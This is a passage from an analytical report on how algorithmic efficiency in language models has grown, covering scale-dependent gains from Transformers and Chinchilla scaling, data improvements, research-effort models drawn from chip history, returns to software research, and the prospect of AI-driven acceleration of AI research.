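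Sanderson and colleagues tested combinations of changes by adding them to an older baseline. They trained two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 updates each. One of the changes, FlashAttention, reorganizes the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data.

| Change added | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
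| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Product of the three | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| All three together, measured | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Here the gains nearly multiply. The combination delivered 96% of the predicted logarithmic gain in the smaller model and 90% in the larger one. The Retro Transformer showed a different result, so researchers have to test each new set of changes together rather than assume either outcome.

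The table also shows that the combined gain halved on a logarithmic scale in a model only about twice as large. The runs were short (full training of the larger model takes about 600,000 updates), so part of the decline may reflect how far each model had got in its training. The measure also misses some savings in training time. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but its gain is 1.00 because it doesn't reduce the number of updates the model needs.

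### How a gain can grow with compute

The small gains from single changes could not explain a 22,000-fold improvement, so Gundlach and colleagues asked whether some gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers in eight widths, with up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. For each design, they recorded the lowest loss any model reached with a given amount of compute. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and fitted a power law to the rest, the *reducible loss*.

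Suppose the fits for an old and a new method are

old method: reducible loss = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

new method: reducible loss = *B* × *C*^(−*b*).

A developer trains a model with the new method and compute *C*. To match it, the old method needs a larger amount *C′*, at which the two losses are equal:

*A* × *C′*^(−*a*) = *B* × *C*^(−*b*).

Solving for *C′* gives (*A*/*B*)^(1/*a*) × *C*^(*b*/*a*). The compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*, so

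gain = (*A*/*B*)^(1/*a*) × *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger, the gain rises with compute. When compute grows exponentially over time, so does the gain, even if nobody invents a new algorithm.

The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. These small differences have a large effect on the compute required. Halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute for the LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for the modern Transformer.

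According to the paper, the gain over an LSTM grows by 63% a year if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. This implies that the exponent *b*/*a* − 1 is ln 1.63 divided by ln 4.1, or about 0.35. The fitted exponents give 0.33 for the Retro Transformer and 0.39 for the modern one, so they are consistent with the published growth rate.

Gundlach and colleagues found little sign that the benefits of the other changes depend on scale. The advantage of Adam over SGD stayed roughly constant, and they treat the gap between the Retro and modern Transformers as constant too. But if the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the gain from the newer components would double between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP. These experiments are too small to distinguish such a difference from noise.

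### The reconstruction for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the trend for notable models reached in 2023. They combined the result with a calculation for model size and an estimate from other papers for *mixture-of-experts* models. These models contain many sub-networks, or experts, and run only a few for each token.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of log total |
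|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes account for 88% of the logarithmic gain, and both depend on scale. The factor of 2.6 is roughly the product of 1.33 from the newer Transformer components and 2 from mixture-of-experts.

The second row of the table is a correction of an earlier mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers spend most of any additional compute on a larger model and relatively little on more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data in the same proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later work found that Kaplan's result came partly from using small models and leaving some parameters out of the count.

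Switching to the Chinchilla rule is an unusual scale-dependent improvement because the gap between it and the rule it replaced first narrows and then widens as compute rises. According to Forethought, the two rules are about equally good at 10²⁰ FLOP, so a developer who compared them at that scale would have seen no reason to switch. By 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the gain from switching is 3.7.

The reconstruction can also separate the Transformer's initial gain from its later growth. The gains in the first two rows multiply to about 1,300-fold. At 63% a year, the gain grows 19-fold in six years, so a gain of about 70-fold was available in 2017 and larger training runs produced the rest of the increase. The starting value is plausible, since Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain for translation, and Sanderson and colleagues put the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold from published translation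 results. The upper end of their range is less reliable because it comes from a comparison with an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks and so takes more compute than a single network.

The total of 3,360 applies only at one amount of compute. OpenAI used about 1,600 times as much on GPT-4 in the same year. With an exponent of 0.33 to 0.35, the gain over an LSTM at that scale would be 11 to 13 times as large as that total, or roughly 40,000. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the measured gain was 7.9. Developers using the same methods in the same year could therefore have had efficiency gains that differed by a factor of thousands. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that new algorithms can widen the gap between large and small developers.

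### The choice of reference

The apparent rate of progress depends on the older method used for comparison, because the gain does. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, and never changes the method. The table assumes that its gain over an LSTM starts at 100. A *dense* Transformer runs all its parameters for every token.

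| Years elapsed | Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 266 | 2 |
| 3 | 68.9 | 433 | 2 |
| 4 | 283 | 706 | 2 |

For the same models, algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against Transformers. Effective compute therefore grows 6.7-fold a year in LSTM terms and 4.1-fold in Transformer terms. Both rates correspond to the same fall in reducible loss, about 12% a year, because a given increase in compute reduces an LSTM's loss by less. A forecaster can use either reference, but a forecast that combines efficiency growth measured against LSTMs with the returns to compute of Transformers counts the effect of scale twice.

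Measuring transistor density, by contrast, does not require choosing a reference chip. A chip with 100 million transistors per square millimeter is twice as dense as one with 50 million.

The column is flat partly because Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models give a constant 2-fold gain. They did not train such models, and the figure was a provisional estimate. Other work suggests that the gain is larger and grows with scale. Forethought cites one paper's estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another's of 20-fold at only 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both papers the gain keeps rising with compute.

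A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a post that announced the paper, suggests why some comparisons find smaller gains. By the commenter's reading of a 2025 paper, a model that uses one in eight of its experts has a 3-fold gain, and one that uses one in 32 has a 6-fold gain. To achieve these gains, the models need three and six times as much training text per active parameter, respectively, as a dense model. A comparison that uses the same ratio of text to parameters for both kinds of model would therefore understate the gain.

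If the right figure at 10²² FLOP is 7 instead of 2, the total for 2023 rises from 3,360 to about 12,000, and efficiency also grows when a dense Transformer is the reference. The growth rate would still depend on the reference, but the rate relative to a dense Transformer probably wouldn't be exactly zero.

### Weak points in the extrapolation

The trained models were very small. A loss of 5.3 is equivalent to choosing among 200 equally likely tokens. The speedrun's target loss of 3.28, measured on different text, is equivalent to choosing among about 27. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, so the Transformers had little distant text to use.

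Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the step from these experiments to frontier models as "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is even greater for the LSTM, whose largest runs in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. A 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to do as well, twice the compute of GPT-4.

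Over such distances, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the result. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, its disadvantage against the Retro Transformer would grow 16-fold between 10¹⁷ and 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead of 48-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives a range of 485 to 35,860 for the overall gain and, when they allow for more uncertainty, 17 to 2.16 million. The abstract they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026 put the overall gain at 6,930. The paper's November 2026 version puts it at about half that, because the estimate for the change from LSTM to Transformer fell from 725 to 352.

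The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage in the tests. Gundlach and colleagues put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for each design, and improved their LSTM by removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But they took most other settings from a 2017 LSTM with 10 million parameters. They also used a single layer at every size, after finding that two layers did worse at the smallest and largest sizes. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap or change the LSTM's exponent.

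The Transformer's exponent has more support because it agrees with another group's range of 0.092 to 0.106, found with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and similar data. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data, so the exponent is not the same in every setup. The gain depends on the ratio of the two exponents, and nobody has measured that ratio for language models at a larger scale.

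*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) provides an independent check from speech recognition. It finds exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. The LSTMs were better at small sizes and the Transformers gained more from additional compute, so the effect has the same direction, but it is weaker. The exponent *b*/*a* − 1 is 0.18, which would make the gain grow by 29% a year if compute grew 4.1-fold a year. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, the gain would increase 8-fold, compared with 56-fold for an exponent of 0.35.

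*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modernized descendant of the LSTM, reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same training compute. The comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM that developers had before 2017 still holds. But the result suggests that much of the older design's weakness could be fixed, so developers might have closed part of the gap through a series of smaller steps instead of a single leap.

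Sanderson and colleagues also looked for changes that help more at larger scale, but these results are less convincing. They report that multi-query attention, which lets parts of the attention mechanism share data, had a gain of 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger one. Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, had gains of 0.52 and 0.96. But in the larger model, both variants reached a lower loss than the baseline ever did, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1. The advantage may well grow with model size, but these numbers are not good evidence of how fast, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

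### Inventions the experiments left out

A comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that Gundlach and colleagues ablated only six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. The missing ones include the Muon optimizer, which the comment credits with a roughly twofold gain, and many techniques in recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One of the paper's authors replied that these techniques are important but came after the first half of 2023, where the study ends. That answers the criticism of the reconstruction for 2023, but the reconstruction can't show whether a few large changes have dominated since then.

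The comment gives a more difficult example from within the period. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, needed about a tenth as much compute as two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. No technique in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference. Another participant replied that Gopher had better data, including about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison does not show whether the difference came from better data, unpublished methods or more careful tuning, and an ablation of published inventions would not measure any of these.

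The reconstruction also leaves out data and tokenizers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other papers that better datasets contributed a factor of about 3 and better tokenizers about 1.6. Multiplied together, these give 4.8, which would explain most of the 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000. This agreement only weakly supports either total, since both are extrapolations with ranges that cover several orders of magnitude.

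### Better data and better model recipes

An experiment from September 2026 measured the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection is OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, which is much more carefully filtered. The experimenters trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on any one collection would favor models trained on similar text.

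At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51-fold per year. Moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24-fold per year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains.

The recipe gain is of the same order as the other small-scale results for newer Transformer components, which range from 1.33 to 3.5. All the recipes are Transformers, so the gain excludes the change from LSTMs. It also excludes the benefit of Chinchilla scaling, because the experimenters chose the best model size for each combination and compute budget. Without those two large changes, six years of published work on models yielded about two doublings.

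The gains from the recipe and the data don't fully multiply. Their product is 44, but the experimenters measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They still describe the two kinds of progress as mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe to one for the data explains 88% of the variation in test scores. The effects on test scores can add even though the compute gains don't fully multiply, because an extra point takes more compute at some levels of performance than at others.

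Progress was also uneven. Models trained on The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code and court opinions, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little on these tests. The NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at smaller budgets but worse at the largest. The yearly averages therefore include declines that a record of best results would leave out.

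Several features of the design limit how widely the 12.0 and 3.7 apply. Some kinds of text improve scores on the ten tests more than others, and a programming test would probably rank the collections differently. The grid covering every combination used one training run for each, so individual entries are noisy. All models shared a tokenizer, and the experimenters tuned mainly the learning rate, so a recipe that needed other adjustments could look worse than it is. The data factor covers filtering and selection of public web text, not synthetic text or material from paid experts.

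Scale could shift the balance between data and model improvements in either direction. The choice of text matters a great deal for small models because they have little capacity, while large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a paper in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until unfiltered text was better. Much research on the model side aims to prevent failures in large runs, such as sudden spikes in the updates. A technique that makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP possible may bring no measurable gain at 10¹⁹. Gundlach and colleagues similarly note that several changes they tested did little for efficiency but made training more reliable.

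Epoch AI considers both better data and scale-dependent methods important, and doubts that either alone can explain estimates as high as its own best guess of 10-fold a year. It notes in its newsletter that models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Statistical fits to past models can't settle the matter. In their 2025 analysis of benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether efficiency rises equally fast at every scale, so they assumed that it does.

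### Progress with compute held constant

Forethought used the first version of the Gundlach paper to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved if training runs had stayed the same size. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every run had used 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the change to Transformers. In the revised reconstruction, the changes that don't depend on scale improved efficiency only 2.6-fold from 2017 to 2023, or one doubling about every four years. The two large changes are too few to estimate how often such changes arrive.

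Larger training runs increase the gain from known methods and also make new scale-dependent methods easier to recognize. If a new method's advantage over a well-tuned old one grows with compute, a small experiment may show a modest gain or even a loss, while a large one makes the advantage obvious. Forethought points out that a badly built Transformer would still easily beat an LSTM at today's scale.

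Reasoning training may be another example, although no one has measured how its gain changes with compute. Developers reward a model for correct answers, so it can learn only if it already solves some of the problems. Forethought considers this a reason to expect such training to work poorly on models below a certain size, but calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive.

These possibilities matter for proposals to limit AI development. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, because its designers assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. Forethought argues that if much of that fall depends on ever larger runs, the cap would be more effective than the designers assume and the research restrictions less necessary. In that case, a plan that let training runs grow while trying to slow algorithmic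 progress would be less effective than expected, because larger runs would increase the efficiency gains and reveal new methods.

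## The research effort and production behind each step

Limits on research can slow a technology only if its pace depends on how much research people do. The long history of computer chips gives us a way to check this. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a processor about every two years for more than four decades, but the later doublings may have taken far more people and money than the early ones.

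### Research effort in the chip industry

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They divided the total by the average wage of highly educated workers, and so measured research effort as the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. The final version of the paper, published in 2020, has the same 18-fold figure.

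The size of the increase depends on which spending is counted. Companies such as IBM and Samsung do a lot of research unrelated to chips, so Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate the relevant share. Their estimates of the increase range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on the method. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects the growth of one company.

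Bloom and colleagues measured the growth of the technology less carefully. They assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout, a continuous rate of 35% a year (41% from one year to the next). If growth stayed constant while effort rose 18-fold, each researcher contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971.

Economists describe this with a simple model. Let *A* be the level of the technology and *R* the research effort. Then

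growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*p* × *A*^(−*q*).

Here *k* is a constant. The exponent *p* measures how much extra researchers help at any one time, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent *q* measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. Growth stays constant only if *R*^*p* rises as fast as *A*^*q*, so

growth rate of *R* = (*q*/*p*) × growth rate of *A*.

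For chips, *q*/*p* is 6.8/35, or about 0.19, so each doubling of the transistor count took 2^0.19 = 1.14 times as much research effort as the one before. That 14% increase is small, but it compounded over more than 21 doublings in 43 years, which is enough to explain the 18-fold rise in research effort. By the same method, Bloom and colleagues get a ratio of 3.4 for the productivity of the whole US economy, where each doubling would take about ten times as much effort as the one before.

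The model also gives an estimate of how transistor counts would have grown if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. If *p* is 1 and effort is fixed, *A* grows by a factor of (1 + *qgt*)^(1/*q*) over *t* years, where *g* is the initial growth rate. With *q* = 0.19, the transistor count would have risen roughly 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of 3-million-fold, and by then it would have been doubling only every eight years.

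### What the chip data cannot settle

That estimate depends on *p*, which the data don't determine. Different values of *p* fit the record equally well if the ratio *q*/*p* stays the same. With *p* = 0.75, fixed effort would have produced roughly a 3,000-fold gain. As *p* approaches zero, effort matters less and the gain under fixed effort approaches the full 3-million-fold.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production* that when effort and technology both grow exponentially, their growth rates determine only the ratio of the two exponents. In the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the US economy, research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 yearly observations are only about as useful as three for estimating the exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, at the usual 5% level, that research effort had no effect on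 US productivity.

Such a test is impossible for chips because their growth is assumed to be constant. The case that effort mattered rests more on common sense. Dozens of competing companies would be unlikely to have paid for 18 times as much research if they could have had the same chips without it. This is a good reason to believe that *p* is above zero, but it doesn't establish its value.

The model also does not easily explain the recent slowdown. At the pace of TSMC's newest nodes, logic density would double only about every 11 years. If *p* is at most 1 and the ratio of *q* to *p* is the same as in the past, density would have to rise at least several hundredfold at constant effort before growth slowed that much, but it has risen far less since the mid-2010s. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* attributes much of the slowdown in computing power to the unsustainable growth of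 the research needed. If so, the difficulty must have increased faster than it did before 2014, as one would expect near a physical limit.

### Factory costs and the growing economy

Each new node requires spending on new factories as well as research. According to an industry rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a leading-edge chip factory doubles about every four years. At that pace, it would rise about 1,000-fold in forty years, while a transistor count that doubles every two years would rise about a million-fold. The cost per transistor could still fall a lot, but only for a company that sold enough chips to keep the factory running at capacity.

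Rising research effort may be normal. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* objects that Bloom and colleagues divide a percentage growth rate by an absolute number of researchers. A successful startup hires more people as it grows, and nobody worries that its revenue growth per employee is falling. An economy that reinvests a constant share of its output in research will also spend exponentially more on research. The essay cites a calculation by the blogger Scott Alexander that if US economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be 50% a year and the average income would be $50 million.

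Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar point about chips. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. Research productivity rose in absolute terms. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the number of transistors engineers added to a chip each year, divided by the number of researchers, increased about 165,000-fold.

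These objections are fair criticisms of the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", which Bloom and colleagues themselves qualify. They define an idea as a constant proportional improvement, and say a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the objections don't remove the need for rising effort. Spending a constant share of national output on research doesn't meet that need, because wages rise along with output, so the number of researchers it pays for grows only as fast as the workforce. For effort to grow 6.8% a year, the chip industry had to take a growing share of the world's researchers.

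The Roots of Progress accepts that this makes an end to population growth a serious problem. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip companies could outgrow the rest of the economy for so long because nearly every industry wanted better computers.

### Learning from production

Sales may have mattered for another reason. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an airplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number produced doubles. In symbols,

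cost = *c* × *X*^(−*w*),

where *c* is a constant, *X* is all the output so far and *w* is the strength of the effect. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds a *w* of 0.34 for space launches, so the cost of sending a kilogram to space has fallen by about 21% with each doubling of total launch capacity.

Under Wright's law, the constant step is a doubling of cumulative output, whether or not a new generation of the product arrives in the meantime. The cadence depends on sales. If a factory makes a million units every year, its total reaches 1, 2, 4 and 8 million after 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, so each step takes twice as long as the last. But if yearly output has long grown at a constant rate *g*, cumulative output also grows at *g*, and

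cost = constant × exp(−*wgt*).

If cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of output, and output grows exponentially, then cost falls exponentially over time, as in Moore's law. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. For example, if cost falls 20% with each doubling and output doubles every two years, cost falls 20% every two years.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies, using the data available at past dates to forecast later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was "not far behind", according to a passage quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, for which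 there were few forecasts.

Sahal's argument predicts such a close result for products whose output grew exponentially, so the result doesn't show whether time or production caused the improvement. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the two laws are not necessarily incompatible and calls for more study of the causes. A product whose sales suddenly stopped growing would be a better test. Its cost should keep falling at the old rate if only time matters, but ever more slowly if production matters.

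Causation can also run in both directions, because cheaper products sell better. Suppose sales would grow at a rate *n* if prices stayed the same, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%. If prices follow costs, output grows at the rate

*g* = *n*/(1 − ε*w*).

With *w* = 0.32, ε = 2 and *n* = 3% a year, output grows 8.3% a year. The feedback amplifies ordinary economic growth but keeps it exponential. If ε*w* is 1 or more, growth accelerates instead of settling at a steady rate, for as long as demand keeps responding. This version of Wright's law therefore explains exponential improvement by assuming that something else is already growing exponentially.

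The research model has almost the same form. Tadepalli integrates it over time and shows that *A*^*q* rises with cumulative research, discounted for duplicated work. In the long run, a technology improves by a fixed factor with each doubling of cumulative research, which is Wright's law with research in place of production. For chips, with *p* = 1, that factor is about 36. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so research and production grew together, and it is hard to tell from the chip record which mattered more.

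### Schedules and competition

Neither research nor production explains why new nodes arrived on such a regular schedule. A chip maker can use a new node only when its equipment suppliers are ready, and it needs customers with designs for that node. A shared date, even an arbitrary one, helps them all coordinate.

Competition helped keep chipmakers on schedule. In the 1970s, American firms made most of the world's memory chips, and if several of them ran late, the whole generation of chips could be late. Between 1976 and 1979, five Japanese electronics companies worked together to improve their manufacturing, with partial funding from their government. They then brought 64-kilobit memory chips to market almost two years before most American firms.

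American firms had tried to introduce techniques that would also serve the following generation of chips, but unforeseen problems delayed them. Japanese firms instead upgraded their 16-kilobit designs. Production costs fell quickly as volume rose, so the first firms to sell a chip could undercut the rest. A company could lose its market by moving too slowly or by attempting too large a step. This pressure favored steps of similar size at similar intervals.

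But shared expectations can't explain the whole record. The number of components on a chip grew fastest before 1975, almost twenty years before the first American roadmap, and Moore later doubted that anyone had planned a business around even the revised forecast of 1975. Naik's argument about roadmaps also implies that coordination can make progress regular but can't explain why it is exponential, since companies could just as easily agree to add a fixed number of transistors every year. They could keep doubling on schedule only while research and sales grew enough to sustain it. Once that became too difficult, the sizes in node names kept shrinking by a factor of 0.7, but the circuits themselves no longer shrank at that rate.

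### Returns to software research

AI developers have no comparable roadmap for algorithms, so any steady progress there more likely comes from growing research effort. The key quantity is the *returns to research*, *r* = *p*/*q*. Doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency if *r* is 1 and quadruples it if *r* is 2. For chips, *r* is about 5.

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for several kinds of software. The SAT solvers in the table below check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Reinforcement learning trains programs through trial and error, and its efficiency here refers to how much practice the programs need.

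| Software | Measure of effort | Estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

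Chess has by far the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source program, record its playing strength and the number of tests they run each day. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Effort and efficiency were only weakly correlated, so the researchers could estimate the exponents separately, at 0.39 for *p* and 0.48 for *q*. They also found statistically significant evidence that more testing led to faster progress.

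Steadily growing effort doesn't guarantee steps of similar size. In the chess record, for example, efficiency made one very large jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues had to fit a model that allows sudden jumps, and even then its simulations rarely produced one as large.

Chess also shows how the simpler method that Bloom and colleagues used for chips can mislead. Dividing efficiency growth of 55% a year by testing growth of 23% gives an *r* of 2.4, about three times the fitted value of 0.83. This division is correct only after growth has settled at its long-run rate. With an *r* of 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19% a year. In the model, growth gets most of the way to its long-run rate in about 1/(*p* × growth rate of *R*) years, which is 11 years for chess, as long as the whole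 record. For chips, it takes about 15 years if *p* is 1, and the record covers 43 years, so the simpler method is less likely to mislead.

The other four estimates are much weaker. Each rests on one average growth rate, so it depends heavily on the assumptions Erdil and colleagues made in advance. Counting authors also misses ideas from neighboring fields and the compute that researchers use for experiments.

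### People and compute in language-model research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill tried to count compute as part of research effort for language models. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Based on rough shares of spending, they assumed a weight of two thirds for compute and one third for staff. Under that assumption, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. With a 3-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, *r* is ln 3 divided by ln 3.2, or about 0.96.

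The value of *r* depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's newer best guess, 10-fold a year, would make *r* about 2. But part of that progress may come from larger training runs, which increase the gains from scale-dependent improvements without any new research. Forethought estimates that efficiency would have doubled only every 13 months if training runs had stayed the same size, and counting only that growth gives an *r* of about 0.56.

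OpenAI also benefits from research done elsewhere, especially at universities. Ho and Whitfill think outside research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's own. If so, total effort grew less than their figures imply, and the true *r* is higher.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at individual steps. He listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Nine needed almost no compute, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and so don't require a full training run to check. For the rest, the compute used rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware rose 2.14-fold a year.

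Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this increase. Performance per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments behind an innovation roughly doubled every year. OpenAI's compute spending grew faster than that. If a company in its position devoted a constant share of its compute to such experiments, it could pay for almost twice as many each year as the year before. That would shorten the time between innovations, unless a larger share of the experiments failed.

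Rising compute use doesn't prove that innovations became harder to find. Researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments, and Barnett points out that they could have managed with less. But the published figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which can be essential. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

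Using more compute to find an improvement does not always make the improvement larger. The paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the paper on RMSNorm, a simpler normalization formula, used 1.4 × 10²⁰, more than three times as much. Yet in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, RMSNorm improved efficiency by only 9%, whereas the Transformer was about six times as efficient as its predecessor even at very small scale. Barnett suggests that future work compare compute and gains across many innovations.

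Barnett mainly wanted to test whether limits on compute would slow research. About half of the innovations would have been possible within the compute used to train GPT-2, or on hardware no faster than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But a count of innovations gives the Transformer the same weight as RMSNorm. A small laboratory could have invented the Transformer under either limit, but would have gained much less from it without larger training runs.

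If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation that needs training runs will take about 10²⁴ FLOP of experiments. A compute limit near that level could then slow research more than it would have in the past.

### AI systems as researchers

So far, effort has meant people and the chips they use. AI systems that do research could add to that effort and so change how often steps arrive. If they tripled effort once and it then grew at its old rate, steps of the same size would at first arrive about 1.5 times as often with the *p* of 0.39 from chess, or three times as often with *p* = 1. The speedup would fade as further progress became harder. Efficiency would end up 3^*r* times what it would have been otherwise, or about 2.9 times for an *r* of 0.96, and would again grow at its old rate.

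A lasting acceleration requires feedback. If AI systems do all the research, and a company can run more of them as its algorithms improve, *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes *k* × *A*^(*p*−*q*), which keeps rising if *p* is larger than *q*, that is, if *r* is above 1. The chip industry had an *r* of about 5 without this continued acceleration, because better chips did not automatically lead to more researchers.

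Some estimates of *r* for AI software are above 1 and others are below it, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats accelerating growth as plausible but not established, and recommends preparing for it. A shortage of compute makes accelerating growth less likely. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort and its supply stays fixed, additional AI researchers contribute only through the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which puts all of them below 1. Even the *r* of 2 implied by 10-fold yearly progress would fall to about 0.7.

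Tadepalli adds that, while some research tasks still require people, the research capacity gained from better AI depends on both how fast effective compute grows and how fast AI takes over those tasks. In the long run, the slower of the two limits the gain.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) guesses that algorithmic efficiency will grow 2-fold a year over the next decade without this feedback and 8-fold a year with it, for ten-year totals of about 1,000-fold and a billion-fold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes such an acceleration as a break with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years, and argues that governments should urgently prepare for it. If this acceleration happens, the average growth rate of the past decade will be a poor guide to the next one, even if it fits past data well.

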